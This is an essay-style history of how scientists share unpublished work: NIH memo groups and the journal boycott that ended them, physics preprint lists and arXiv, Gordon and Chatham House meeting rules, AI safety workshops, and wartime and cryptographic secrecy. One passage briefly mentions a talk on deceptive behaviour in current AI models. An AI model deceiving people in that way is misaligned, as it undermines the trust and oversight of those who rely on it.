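The lack of refereeing mattered less than critics suggested because, by Cobb's account, journals had already accepted about a third of the articles before they went out as memos. For the rest, Green argued that only a fool would send poor work to 700 experts. His argument assumes that the experts read the memos, but in the final survey members estimated that they read only about 40 per cent of them completely or in large part. Members of the nucleic acids group read no further than the title or summary of two-thirds of them.

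That summer, *Nature* published several hostile editorials about the groups and a proposal for a similar exchange in physics. One listed the memos' faults as "inaccessibility, impermanence, illiteracy, uneven quality, and lack of considered judgment". It suggested the NIH could do more good by helping journals become more efficient. In November, Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, asked who needed "government-subsidized shoddy" merchandise.

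### The editors' boycott

In January 1966 Albritton had asked 39 members who also edited journals whether the groups threatened their journals. Most thought not, including John Edsall of the *Journal of Biological Chemistry*, who was passing on the view of an international commission of biochemical editors.

The same commission met in Vienna on 10 and 11 September. This time Edsall and the editors of *Biochemistry*, the *Biochemical Journal*, the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and *Biochimica et Biophysica Acta* agreed to propose a boycott to their editorial boards. Their journals would refuse any paper that had gone through a group, and authors would have to stop circulating papers through the groups once a journal had accepted them. The editors may have changed their minds because the new nucleic acids group had brought in well over a thousand scientists since Albritton's inquiry, many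 of them in fields these journals covered.

The editors wrote privately to the NIH, but *Nature* reported their decision on 1 October. Green complained that the editors had not consulted the publications committee of the American Society of Biological Chemists before telling the NIH.

On 18 November *Science* printed a letter from Eugene Confrey of the NIH announcing that the groups would close on 1 March 1967. He gave two reasons: the experiment had achieved its purpose by showing that the idea worked, and the groups had grown to the limit of what the NIH's facilities could handle. According to *Predecessors of preprint servers* (Till, 2001), Confrey thought the NIH had to either extend the scheme to many more fields or suspend it.

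### Boycott or budget?

Cobb puts most of the blame on the journals. In the University of Manchester's *Lost manuscript shines light on 1960s publishing controversy* (2017), he suspected that the real issue was the threat to publishers' "income and prestige". Green had said much the same about prestige in 1967, though he was defending a scheme he had helped to create. The editors may have been sincerely worried about standards, but the effect on the groups would have been the same. Most memos were articles that their authors wanted to publish, and few biochemists could do without five leading journals to reach colleagues a few months sooner.

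The timing also supports Cobb, since the NIH announced the closure less than ten weeks after the Vienna meeting. But the budget was a problem too. Albritton had described the seven groups as a trial for a service that might have 250 to 300 groups. If the new groups had cost as much on average as the existing ones, the full service would have cost about $14 million to $17 million a year. Albritton himself accepted that the groups could not continue without outside money.

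Cost is a good explanation for why the NIH didn't expand the scheme, but a weaker one for why it closed every group so quickly. The NIH could have saved money by limiting membership, splitting the larger groups or asking members to pay, but these measures would not have persuaded the editors to accept papers that had already circulated. Till counted the boycott, the loss of NIH funding and continuing opposition from senior scientists among the main barriers to preprints in biology.

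A later case suggests that publishers could stop a preprint scheme even when it didn't have large printing costs. In 1999 Harold Varmus, then head of the NIH, proposed an electronic archive of biomedical preprints. Most of the individual scientists who responded supported him, but journal publishers lobbied hard against it. A federation of American biological societies threatened to use its influence in Congress over the NIH's budget. Within four months Varmus had given up on the preprints and settled for an archive of papers that journals had accepted.

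The boycott is therefore the most likely reason the groups closed when they did, and the cost of running them probably made the NIH less willing to resist the boycott. Growth made both problems worse, since each new member added to the printing costs and gave the editors more reason to worry. This explanation is partly guesswork, because Confrey's stated reasons did not include the boycott and, according to Cobb, no archive of the groups exists.

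Either the NIH or the journals could end the scheme, because it depended on NIH money and on journals continuing to accept papers that had already circulated. Only the interferon group found a way to continue. After 93 per cent of its members voted to keep going, it got support from the American Institute of Biological Sciences, limited memos to eight pages and printed them at a reduced size. The group had about 250 members and was still circulating memos in the late 1970s.

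## How did physicists open their preprint lists, and what stayed closed?

High-energy physicists, who study elementary particles, were already mailing one another preprints when the NIH set up its first group in 1961. By 1970 they were exchanging about 3,000 papers a year without a central office, more than all seven NIH groups had circulated in six years. Librarians later told people outside the mailing lists which papers existed, and in 1991 a physicist made the papers themselves available to anyone on the computer network.

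### Who was on the lists

*Preprints in Particles and Fields* (1970), by Rosenfeld, Wakerling and colleagues, describes how preprints were mailed from two Californian laboratories, the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC) and the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley. Since about the mid-1950s, it had been common for a physicist or his group to mail copies of an article to everyone on a list when he submitted it to a journal. The group chose the names, and its laboratory paid for the mailing. Most high-energy groups at Berkeley had lists of several hundred people, and SLAC's theorists once had a list of 900 addresses.

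Moravcsik wrote in *Physics Information Exchange*, a 1966 magazine article, that authors tended to put every great name in physics on their preprint lists, whether or not those people were interested. They often left out young scientists, people at small institutions and researchers in poorer countries, who might need preprints most.

The fullest early account is by Luisella Goldschmidt-Clermont, a social scientist who spent ten years as an information officer at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In *Communication Patterns in High-Energy Physics*, Goldschmidt-Clermont (1965) wrote that haphazard mailing tended to create a "privileged class" of people on the lists. Full-length articles typically took seven or eight months to reach a journal's subscribers. In that time, a team could plan an expensive experiment and get it well under way before learning that somebody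 else had already finished a similar one. Special journals for short "letters" took only five or six weeks, but two out of three letters in particle physics still had no full paper more than two years later, so readers who relied on them might never get the details.

Some large laboratories had found a partial remedy. Their librarians asked authors to add the library to their lists, then displayed the preprints that arrived and circulated a list of titles to staff about once a week. At one such service, staff could see a preprint about ten days after its author had mailed it, and a median of seven months before the journal issue arrived. An unknown junior researcher could now get the same head start as a famous colleague in the same building. Goldschmidt-Clermont thought that most small laboratories and university departments would find such a service too difficult or too expensive. Physicists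 who left SLAC often asked its library to keep mailing them its list.

She proposed a cooperative service for the whole field but wasn't sure who would start it. The big laboratories had the means, but they were already well informed and so less aware of the need.

Zaltman (1974), in *A note on an international invisible college for information exchange*, identified an elite group of high-energy physicists in several countries who were in relatively frequent contact and whose colleagues thought they were doing the most important work in the field. As with Crane's surveys, the contact could be a cause or a result of good work.

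### The Physics Information Exchange

In March 1965 Michael Moravcsik, a theorist at Livermore, suggested that each large field of physics should have a clerk to list all new preprints every fortnight. That September Charles Gottschalk of the US Atomic Energy Commission proposed the more ambitious Physics Information Exchange. An author would send it one good copy of a paper, and within a week it would post duplicates to about 300 local preprint libraries around the world, whose members would share them and pay nothing. Moravcsik supported the plan partly because it would help physicists who worked far from the main centres.

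Simon Pasternack, who edited *The Physical Review*, argued against it in the same issue of *Physics Today* as Moravcsik's article. He wrote that distribution on that scale would amount to publication, whatever its supporters called it. Without referees to remove errors and obscurities, each reader would waste time on the same flaws. If physicists read only the unrefereed version, referees would also stop taking care over the final one. He suggested that journals try refusing, for a year, any paper whose author had sent out more than 75 or 100 preprints.

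Moravcsik answered that preprints had never been a substitute for journals, and that comments from colleagues before publication would make editors' work easier. Pasternack also predicted that the exchange would save no money, because authors who sent papers to preprint libraries still kept their personal lists. He was right about past practice, but authors soon changed it. By 1970 both Californian laboratories had cut their lists after finding that libraries could reach nearly everyone on them, and many other institutions were making similar cuts.

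In 1967, a study by the American Institute of Physics recommended a trial of the exchange, starting with an announcement list and adding copies of papers later. The trial would have cost about $360,000 over 18 months. In April 1968, a new division of the American Physical Society decided to support only a list. Cobb describes the list as a reduced version of the exchange, run for a trial year, whereas Rosenfeld's team, who worked on the list, presented it as a much cheaper alternative.

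### Listing the papers instead of mailing them

SLAC's librarians had noticed that the average user read only two or three of the 50 to 75 preprints their local list announced at a time, or about 4 per cent.

To see how much difference this makes, take 3,000 preprints a year and 1,600 readers, roughly the numbers involved in 1969. Mailing everything to everyone would take

3,000 × 1,600 = 4.8 million copies a year.

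Sending one copy of each paper to 300 shared libraries would take 900,000. If readers saw a list and asked only for the 4 per cent they wanted, authors would have to send

0.04 × 4.8 million = 192,000 copies,

and fewer still if some readers shared. The central office would only have to print and post the list.

The first issue of *Preprints in Particles and Fields* came out in January 1969. It went out on Friday and listed everything that had reached SLAC's library by five o'clock on Wednesday. At first the Atomic Energy Commission paid for it, at about $8 a year for each of 1,600 subscribers. CERN's own list served Europe. Of the 1,031 people who replied to an early survey, only 29 wanted to stop receiving it. A section called "Anti-preprints" gave journal references for preprints that had since been published, so libraries could throw them away and editors could correct citations. According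 to SLAC's history of its library, the section placated journal editors who had been hostile.

With the list, anyone could find out what preprints existed, which had previously depended on knowing the right people. But a reader still had to ask the author for a copy, and physicists in distant places often complained that preprints came very late or not at all.

In 1974 the library's catalogue became SPIRES-HEP, a computer database that physicists could search. Its founders expected it to level off at no more than 5,000 records, but by 2009 it had over 750,000. In the late 1980s the librarians wanted to store the papers too, but they didn't have the staff to collect and handle them.

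### From an email list to an archive

By then high-energy physicists commonly used email. They also typed their papers in TeX, a typesetting program whose files are plain text, so an ordinary email could hold a complete article with its equations.

Joanne Cohn began emailing papers to interested colleagues after a string theory conference in 1989, according to *Women's Representation in Mathematics Subfields* (2015). She was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and she collected and forwarded the papers by hand. Reyes-Galindo (2016), in *Automating the Horae*, puts the core of her list at 150 to 180 physicists. Ginsparg (2011), in *It was twenty years ago today*, remembers over a hundred people on it, mostly younger postdocs and graduate students, a group that authors often left off their mailing lists for printed preprints.

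Storage was a problem because every message contained a whole paper, and physicists on shared computers might have room for only half a megabyte of files. In June 1991, at the Aspen Center for Physics in Colorado, a physicist worried aloud that emailed articles would use up his allocation while he was travelling. Paul Ginsparg, who had recently moved to Los Alamos National Laboratory and had a 105-megabyte disk to himself, realised that one computer could hold everyone's papers.

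He wrote the software in a couple of afternoons, and the first paper arrived on 14 August. An author emailed in a TeX file, and the program gave it a number based on the date and announced it to subscribers. Anyone who emailed a request received the full text automatically. SLAC's list had also announced everything and left readers to request what they wanted, but distant readers had relied on authors to mail them copies.

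Ginsparg expected about 100 papers a year from one small subfield and received 400 in the first six months. He had planned to delete each paper after three months, by which time the printed copies would be available. Within a month a colleague pointed out that the archive was more convenient than hunting for a photocopy in his office, so Ginsparg kept everything. The archive soon moved to the web, was later renamed arXiv, and had more than 1.27 million papers by June 2017.

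Ginsparg has said that he wanted to make access fairer. Under the old system, he wrote in 2011, aspiring researchers outside elite institutions were often "out of the privileged loop entirely". In *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017), he wrote that the original intent was to reduce unfairness based on geography and institutional rank, though he also called the first version a quick and dirty expedient. He wrote both accounts long after the archive had succeeded, but physicists had been complaining about the lists since at least 1965. Physicists in less developed countries told him they finally felt included, because they received new ideas promptly and other people read their papers. He gives no figures, and people whom the archive hadn't helped would have had less reason to write to him.

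### Why physics journals went along

Ginsparg wrote in 1994 that the archive was accepted quickly because of an existing "preprint culture" (quoted in Roth, 2025, *Formalizing Informal Communication*). Since the mid-1970s, theorists had routinely mailed papers to large lists of recipients when they submitted them to journals. Vigen (2002), in *New Communication Channels*, also saw arXiv as a faster and cheaper form of a habit more than 40 years old. Physicists were used to colleagues reading their work before referees did, and they accepted a dated preprint as a claim to priority, whereas many biologists accepted only a refereed article.

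That difference can't be the whole explanation, since thousands of biologists had joined the NIH groups. The habit's effect on the journals probably mattered at least as much. Under Pasternack's limit of 75 or 100 copies, *The Physical Review* would have had to reject papers from many of the groups at Berkeley and SLAC. The biochemical editors, by contrast, could boycott a single scheme that was only a few years old.

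By the time journals went online in the mid to late 1990s, physicists were already using arXiv, and Ginsparg thought no journal could risk alienating them by objecting. The American Physical Society, a major publisher and membership body, endorsed the archive in the late 1990s. By 2000, according to Stanford News, an author could submit a paper to *Physical Review* by giving its archive number.

Cheap copying also helped, because an extra reader costs arXiv almost nothing, unlike a new member of an NIH group. By 2017 Cornell University, the Simons Foundation and a network of libraries were sharing the cost of staff and computers, with each library paying $1,500 to $3,000 a year. But low copying costs did not save Varmus's plan for biomedical preprints, which publishers opposed. Acceptance by journals therefore looks like the most important of the three conditions, and physicists were more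 likely to get it because so many already depended on preprints.

### What physicists cite and read

If arXiv removed the wait for the journal, papers posted there should gather citations before publication. Gentil-Beccot, Mele and Brooks (2009) tested this in *Citing and Reading Behaviours in High-Energy Physics* with SPIRES, which counts citations to a preprint and its published version together. They looked at 4,839 articles that five leading journals published in 2005. On the day of publication, the articles on arXiv already had 20 per cent of the citations they would have two years later, while those not on arXiv had none.

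The three also looked at what SPIRES users clicked on in October 2008 when a record linked to both arXiv and the publisher's site. Users chose arXiv more than four times as often. Authors often uploaded a corrected version that matched the published one, so this doesn't mean that users thought the refereeing worthless. The arXiv link also led straight to the full text and worked without a subscription.

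In 2008, papers both on arXiv and in a journal had about five times the citation rate of papers only in a journal. This figure is hard to interpret because nearly everyone in the field posted their work by then, and the few authors who didn't may have been unusual in other ways. Even in 1993, when few papers were on arXiv, those that also appeared in a journal were cited about twice as often as journal-only papers. Gentil-Beccot and her colleagues acknowledged that influential people might have joined first, or that authors might have posted only their better work.

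There is good evidence that high-energy physicists stopped waiting for journals. But the study didn't compare physicists at large and small institutions before and after 1991, so it can't show whether people who had not been on the preprint lists later did more or better work.

### What an open archive leaves out

Anyone can read arXiv, but in May 2025 a new author needed an endorsement from someone already on the platform to post there, according to Roth. That is easy to arrange in a physics department and harder for someone who knows no physicists. Volunteer moderators, who are working scientists, then decide whether each submission could plausibly interest researchers in the field, usually from just the title and abstract. Software flags doubtful papers for a closer look.

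Reyes-Galindo found that getting a paper onto arXiv can depend heavily on institutional resources and on following mainstream research programmes. Authors without contacts in a field, or with slightly unorthodox topics, were more likely to have their papers reclassified or rejected. Authors can appeal, and Ginsparg defends the moderators, who block many attempts every week to use the site as a megaphone for non-scientists. But he also says some pseudo-scientific work has probably got through because its authors had institutional posts and conventional publication records. Affiliation is a convenient sign of competence for a moderator with hundreds of papers to deal with, but relying on it will sometimes let in bad work and keep out good work.

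Readers of the archive may still pay more attention to papers from famous laboratories. The best evidence is a by-product of the citation study. From 2007, one journal made all papers from CERN, SLAC, two other large laboratories and French institutes free on its website. These papers were cited more than the rest, but papers from the same institutions had also been cited more in the five years before the policy began, so free access to the journal doesn't seem to explain the difference. The large laboratories may have produced better papers, or physicists may have been readier to read and cite them, but we can't tell which from the study.

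Insiders can also hear of a result before its author posts it. Some authors wait to post a paper until a journal has accepted it, or even printed it. Experimenters who study solids and liquids were slower than theorists to start using arXiv, partly because they wanted time for follow-up work before anyone else could begin. When authors wait, their close colleagues may have a head start of months, as they did when everyone relied on paper copies.

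Discussion of the papers has mostly stayed private as well. Ginsparg considered adding comments to the site in its early years, but users wanted it only to distribute papers. A 2016 survey of nearly 40,000 users still found strong opposition to comment threads on the main site. Researchers can post a formal reply, but they also discuss papers by private email. A student in a small department can download a paper the morning it appears without knowing that specialists have already found a mistake in it.

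Some technical knowledge never becomes a paper. Goldschmidt-Clermont noticed this among the engineers who built accelerators and detectors. Unlike theorists, these engineers had a machine to show for their work even if they never published. Under pressure to finish it, they wrote rough internal reports in jargon and sent a few dozen copies to other specialists. They rarely found time to turn these into something an outsider could use. Goldschmidt-Clermont suggested giving research teams part-time staff who knew enough physics to do the writing for them, since urging busy scientists to do it would not work.

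She had no such remedy for conversation. Physicists worked out ideas on paper napkins and blackboards, often writing "do not erase" beside the results, but nobody had seriously tried to preserve them. Conferences, including the talk in corridors and at meals, were among the best ways to keep up, and the full proceedings of a major one generally took a year to appear. She passed on a rumour that an oversubscribed conference had accidentally printed its rejection letters on the back of advertisements for temporary jobs there as waiters, ash-tray cleaners and corridor-sweepers, and was now going to be overstaffed.

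## What do off-the-record rules do for people inside and outside the room?

Goldschmidt-Clermont noticed that physicists' conversations left almost no record. Some organisers prevent a record on purpose, because they expect people to say more without one. An off-the-record rule limits what participants may repeat or whom they may name as the source. One well-known rule, used at a series of small scientific meetings called the Gordon Research Conferences, mainly protects the results people share. Another, the Chatham House Rule, comes from a London international affairs institute and protects the speaker.

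### The wording of the two rules

Neil Gordon, a chemist at Johns Hopkins University, held his first conference in the summer of 1931. According to Frontiers of Science's *Foundations, Leadership, and Growth*, he disliked the size of most scientific conferences and the style of their talks. He wanted small groups, led by recognised experts, with plenty of informal discussion. The series now attracts nearly 40,000 people a year to more than 395 conferences, according to Gordon Research Conferences' *History of GRC*. Attendees spend about five days together in a remote place, with talks in the mornings and evenings and the afternoons free.

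By 1937 the organisers had announced limits on recording the talks and on referring to them in public. Under its current *Policies*, Gordon Research Conferences treats anything a participant presents in a talk, poster or discussion as a private communication that is "not for public use". Nobody may quote or publish it, record a talk or photograph a slide without the presenter's written consent. The rule also covers blogs and social media, and the organisation asks authors not to mention the conference in their papers. Presenters may still publish their own work.

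Chatham House adopted its Rule in 1927 (Chatham House, *Our history*) and revised it in 1992 and 2002 (*Chatham House Rule* on Powerbase, a campaigning wiki). Under the current wording, participants are "free to use the information received" but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speakers or of anyone else present. An older version, archived by Greater Wellington Regional Council (2009), also barred participants from mentioning that they had heard the information at a Chatham House meeting. The current version has no such ban. Chatham House reserves the term "off the record" for events that need something stricter than the Rule.

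### One failed experiment under each rule

Suppose a researcher spends four months training a language model to report when it has broken an instruction, and the training doesn't work. She doesn't plan to write it up, but she describes it at a workshop, where another attendee had been about to try the same thing.

Under the Gordon rule, an attendee who hears that an experiment failed can cancel his own plans to run it, because nothing in the policy expressly stops him from acting on what he heard. It is less clear whether he can tell his students why. The policy is about public use, but it lists "communication or sharing" among the things it restricts, so a cautious attendee would ask the presenter first. He needs her written approval to mention the failure in a paper. People at the conference can also check the claim by questioning the presenter over several days. An outsider planning the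 same experiment won't hear about the failure unless the presenter publishes it or lets someone pass it on, and may well waste four months.

Under the Chatham House Rule, he can post the news online the same evening, saying that a researcher at a recent workshop tried this training for four months and failed. The outsider can now reconsider her plans. But she can't find out from the post whom to ask about the details, and the training might have failed because of a small model or a bug in the code. If three attendees each repeat the story, she may think three teams have failed. She can cite a post only as evidence that somebody said it.

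The details may also identify the speaker. If only one company has the kind of model she used, describing the model reveals her employer. The attendee then has to leave out information that readers need to judge the result. This could happen often in a field with only a few frontier labs.

### Do the rules make people say more?

A presenter with a promising result has more to lose. Under the Chatham House Rule, a rival may use the result but can't publicly credit her for presenting it. Under the Gordon rule, a rival may not publish her result, but he can start the obvious next experiment. The Gordon policy also leaves participants responsible for protecting their own intellectual property. Her best protection against being scooped may be that a hundred specialists heard her present the work and would notice if someone else claimed it.

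The Chatham House Rule is more useful to somebody worried about her employer's reaction. The older guidance in the council's archive listed this as a benefit, because the Rule let people speak as individuals. A civil servant can admit that a policy is failing without her minister reading her name in the newspaper.

Both rules plausibly lead to earlier disclosure, but the size of the effect is hard to measure. Life scientists interviewed for *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery* (Chai and Freeman, 2019) said that conferences let them hear about work before it was published. A French epigeneticist remembered learning of microRNAs, small molecules that help control genes, well before any papers appeared. This happened in a railway station on the way to a conference, where it is not obvious that any meeting rule applied.

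Chai and Freeman also followed 1,254 people who attended 15 biology conferences in the Gordon series between 1992 and 1995. They matched each attendee with one or two researchers who had similar interests and records but didn't attend. Going to a conference increased collaboration with other attendees by an estimated 9.4 per cent among people who had never written a paper with another attendee, and by an estimated 19.5 per cent among those who had.

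These people started from zero, and Chai and Freeman added one to each person's yearly number of joint papers before taking logarithms. The 9.4 per cent therefore means roughly 0.09 extra papers a year for somebody who would otherwise have written none. The result depends heavily on the method, and a simpler comparison suggested an increase of more than tenfold. Chai and Freeman corrected for the fact that attendees had chosen to go by predicting attendance from experience, distance to the venue and similarity to the typical attendee. That correction is reliable only if these factors affect collaboration solely through attendance, which is doubtful because biologists with similar interests are more likely to work together anyway.

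The study compared attendees with non-attendees, so it can't show what the privacy rule contributed. The political science conference that the hurricane cancelled would also have produced new partnerships, even though people could download and cite its papers. Privacy therefore can't be essential for forming partnerships, though it may still affect how much people disclose.

### The vote at New Hampton

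A 1973 Gordon conference is a good test of what happens when news shared in private matters to the public. From 11 to 15 June, some 140 biologists, by the count in Time's *Doomsday*, met in New Hampton, New Hampshire, to discuss nucleic acids. Herbert Boyer told them about unpublished work with Stanley Cohen in which they had joined two plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA, that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, cites one account in which Cohen had made Boyer promise not to mention their current work. If so, the private setting may have made Boyer more willing to talk, but it also took away Cohen's say in whether to share the work.

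Two researchers from Cambridge asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Soll, to schedule a discussion of the dangers. On the last morning the participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into them, and agreed to publish the request, which appeared in *Science* that September. Singer and Soll (1973) warned the academy's president that some hybrid molecules might be hazardous to laboratory workers and the public. They described the technique in general terms and named no speaker, but they attached a list of participants, which the Chatham House Rule would have forbidden.

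So the attendees found a way to warn outsiders, about three months after hearing the news themselves. But they did so because most of them agreed. Under today's wording, a presenter could refuse to let anyone publish what he said, which is a serious weakness if the result is dangerous.

The letter led to a temporary halt to some experiments, and to a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where about 150 molecular biologists discussed how to resume them. Its organisers instead invited 16 journalists, who agreed to file no stories until the conference had ended. They also taped the sessions for an archive. Any speaker could ask for the tape to be stopped, but according to Fredrickson nobody did. Scientists can evidently argue about risky work on tape, at least when they know the public will expect an explanation. They might have been less willing to describe a failed experiment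 or a half-finished idea.

According to SNAC's *Gordon Research Conferences*, the conferences' archive is rich in administrative papers but "thin" on science because every talk and discussion was off the record. A historian can therefore find out who attended a conference more easily than what the attendees learned.

### Who gets into a Gordon conference

A strict off-the-record rule matters more to outsiders if they have little chance of getting in. Most participants in a Gordon conference apply to attend, and the chair chooses among the applicants and invites the speakers. In 2005 the conferences averaged 114 participants and ranged from 30 to 174, according to Frontiers of Science's *A Distinctive Operating Formula*.

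Thirty-three corporations gave $1,000 each around 1941, and in return these and later sponsors were for many years guaranteed places for qualified scientists from their laboratories. Industrial scientists outnumbered everyone else in the 1940s and 1950s. The organisers set up a fund in 1950 to help academic and government scientists attend, but the number of academics rose sharply only in the late 1950s, when federal money for research was growing. That money probably made more difference than the fund. By 1969 there were as many academics as industrial scientists, and by about 2005 academics made up 81 per cent of participants.

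Women made up less than 5 per cent of participants until 1970 and 29 per cent in 2005. Over roughly the same period, the share from outside the United States rose from almost 14 per cent in 1971 to more than 34 per cent. These figures can't show whether the chairs chose fairly without data on the make-up of each field or of the applicants. More women were also becoming scientists, so their share would have risen even if the organisers had done nothing.

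Since 1996 the organisers have run seminars where graduate students and postdocs present to one another before joining the main conference. Most conferences now have one. In 2003 the organisers created fellowships to make attendance more diverse. In 2016 they introduced the Power Hour, a session about women in science, according to *Empowering Women*, an article by participants in a conference on fungal infections. The participants complained that the Power Hour came just before a poster session, which put junior researchers with posters to present at a disadvantage.

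At that conference, women's share of the speakers moved steadily towards half between 2011 and 2019, according to *Towards a Fungal Science That Is Independent of Researchers’ Gender*. The trend began before the Power Hour, so the session can't explain all of it.

Posters let people present their work even if the chair hasn't picked them to speak. They began in 1985, when Harold Metcalf was chairing a conference on atomic physics and wasn't allowed to give a talk, so he put up his results in the hallway.

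Chai and Freeman found that experienced researchers were more likely to attend, but that attendees who had first published within the previous ten years were 64 per cent more likely than their seniors to form collaborations with other attendees. Giving more places to junior researchers might therefore do more good than the usual selection, although the juniors who got in may have been unusually able.

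### AI safety meetings under the Chatham House Rule

Several AI safety meetings are publicly known to have used the Chatham House Rule. A meeting with a ban like Gordon's would leave fewer traces, so the known cases probably under-represent strict rules.

In December 2024 Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation held a closed workshop in Singapore on testing AI systems for safety. More than 20 researchers and other professionals from over six countries attended. The hosts published a summary of some common views without attributing any of them, and warned that participants might not endorse all of it. Outsiders could learn what participants thought about testing, but not whether a particular view came from a developer or a regulator.

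Fathom, an American nonprofit, allowed more attribution in *The Ashby Workshops* (2026), its public report on meetings it held under the Rule. The report includes quotations from people who gave explicit consent. Asking for consent could also help with the failed experiment. If the researcher told an organiser before she left that she would answer questions about it, the published summary could name her and readers could check the details with her.

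The *AI Safety Frontier Lab Coordination Workshop*, an invitation-only meeting in New York for frontier lab staff and independent safety researchers, combined the Rule with a limit on content. Its announcement promised discussion of frameworks and protocols, "not proprietary details". That limit makes sense because the Rule lets everyone use what they hear, and anonymity doesn't protect a trade secret. But if a company treats its unsuccessful training methods as secret, its staff couldn't describe them even at a private meeting.

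IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, advises them to keep who said what confidential and suggests that a Chatham House rule might help people speak freely. The advice is reasonable for meetings between rivals or governments, but it reduces accountability. A lab executive could assure the room that her company would delay a dangerous model, and nobody could hold her to it in public. Anonymous opinions are also hard to weigh. The chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) include a suggestion that a pause in some frontier development might be suitable, without naming the person who made it. Readers would take this suggestion more seriously from the head of a frontier lab than from a longstanding critic of the industry.

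Some alignment researchers are willing to speak under their own names. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, gathered over 300 researchers in San Diego in December 2025, and its *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* quotes Adam Gleave's opening remarks on deceptive behaviour in current models. Nearly 200 people attended its Seoul workshop on 6 July 2026, and 22 days later it published *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*.

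## What happened when cryptography split into a secret and a public field?

The biologists who met at New Hampton in 1973 responded to a possible danger by writing a public letter, while physicists worried about uranium in 1939 tried to keep their results within a circle of friendly laboratories. Cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, later split more completely into secret and public fields. Government agencies had most of the experts and kept their work secret, but in the 1970s a few university researchers began solving the same problems in public. Some of the secret work eventually became public, with its dates, so we can compare when each side made the same discovery.

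### The physicists' agreement

Early in 1939 physicists learned that uranium atoms could split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that this could lead to a bomb. Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* how Szilard and his friends asked other laboratories to hold back their findings. Authors would still send papers to journals, so that the date of submission proved who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately, as on a preprint list, but would deliberately leave out anyone working under a dictatorship.

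Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. They strongly doubted that everyone would comply, and they expected to lose credit, and perhaps funding, to whoever published first. In April 1939 they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Germany and Britain then alerted their governments.

A second attempt worked better because by then Europe was at war. In 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee kept the sensitive ones out of print and circulated them to a limited number of people in the field. Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an account of the bomb project published just after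 the war, Smyth stressed that the whole arrangement was voluntary.

Two papers on the discovery of plutonium reached the *Physical Review* in January and March 1941 but were not published until April 1946, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). Two co-authors, Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan, shared a Nobel Prize for this work in 1951, so the five-year delay apparently didn't deprive them of credit. Szilard had worried more about physicists who were not yet well known. He suggested a special fund to compensate them for not publishing, but the government committee he wrote to did very little about secrecy.

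One withheld result may have affected the war. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor. Fermi thought it absurd to keep this quiet, but he did when a senior colleague asked. German scientists measured carbon wrongly, gave up on it and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. But Weart points out that the British also regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. So secrecy may have misled an ally as well as the Germans.

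### Inventing public-key encryption twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. Armies had to produce, deliver and guard enormous numbers of these keys. Public-key encryption removes the need to share a secret key in advance. The recipient makes a pair of related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it.

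In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls how he came to this idea at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's signals intelligence agency. Like everyone else, he had assumed it was impossible until he came across a wartime report from the Bell telephone company about a way of hiding speech. The listener adds noise to the line and subtracts it at his own end, so an eavesdropper hears only a jumble, even though the two speakers have shared no secret. Ellis realised that secure communication was possible if the recipient took part in the encryption. One night in bed he worked out a proof that written messages could be protected in the same way, which he set out in an internal report in January 1970. The proof used impossibly large tables, and he didn't know enough number theory to find a practical method.

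In November 1973, *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) described a method in which the recipient chooses two large prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, and sends out only their product, *N*. The sender raises her message, written as a number, to the power *N*, divides the result by *N* and sends the remainder.

Suppose the primes are 3 and 5, so *N* is 15, and the message is 2. The sender calculates

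2¹⁵ = 32,768 = (2,184 × 15) + 8

and sends 8. The recipient needs a number *d* for which *d* × *N* leaves a remainder of 1 when he divides it by (*P* − 1)(*Q* − 1), which here is 8. The number 7 works, because 7 × 15 is 105, or 13 × 8 + 1. He raises the 8 he received to the power 7:

8⁷ = 2,097,152 = (139,810 × 15) + 2

The remainder is 2, the original message. An eavesdropper knows 15 and 8, but she needs the primes to find *d*. Factoring 15 is easy, but with the methods Cocks knew, the work grew roughly with the fourth root of *N*, so factoring a 200-digit product would take around 10⁵⁰ steps.

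Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, knew nothing of this. They described the idea of public-key encryption at a conference in June 1976. That November they published a method for two strangers to agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper heard everything they sent. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) issued a practical encryption method, now known as RSA after their initials. Cocks's method is a special case of RSA.

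GCHQ kept its papers secret until December 1997, when it began putting them online. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

It is unclear exactly when Malcolm Williamson, a third GCHQ mathematician, discovered the Stanford method, though many summaries give 1974. In January 1974 he wrote up a related scheme that required three messages. His paper on the simpler method, which was nearly identical to Diffie and Hellman's, is from August 1976, three months before theirs. Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier, but doesn't say when.

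### The attack that IBM kept quiet

IBM kept the other well-documented secret. Around 1974 it designed a cipher to protect commercial data such as messages from cash machines. It took technical advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The US government adopted the cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The government published the full method but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected a hidden weakness. Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers, eventually gave the reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, and wrote that IBM had been hiding a strength of the cipher.

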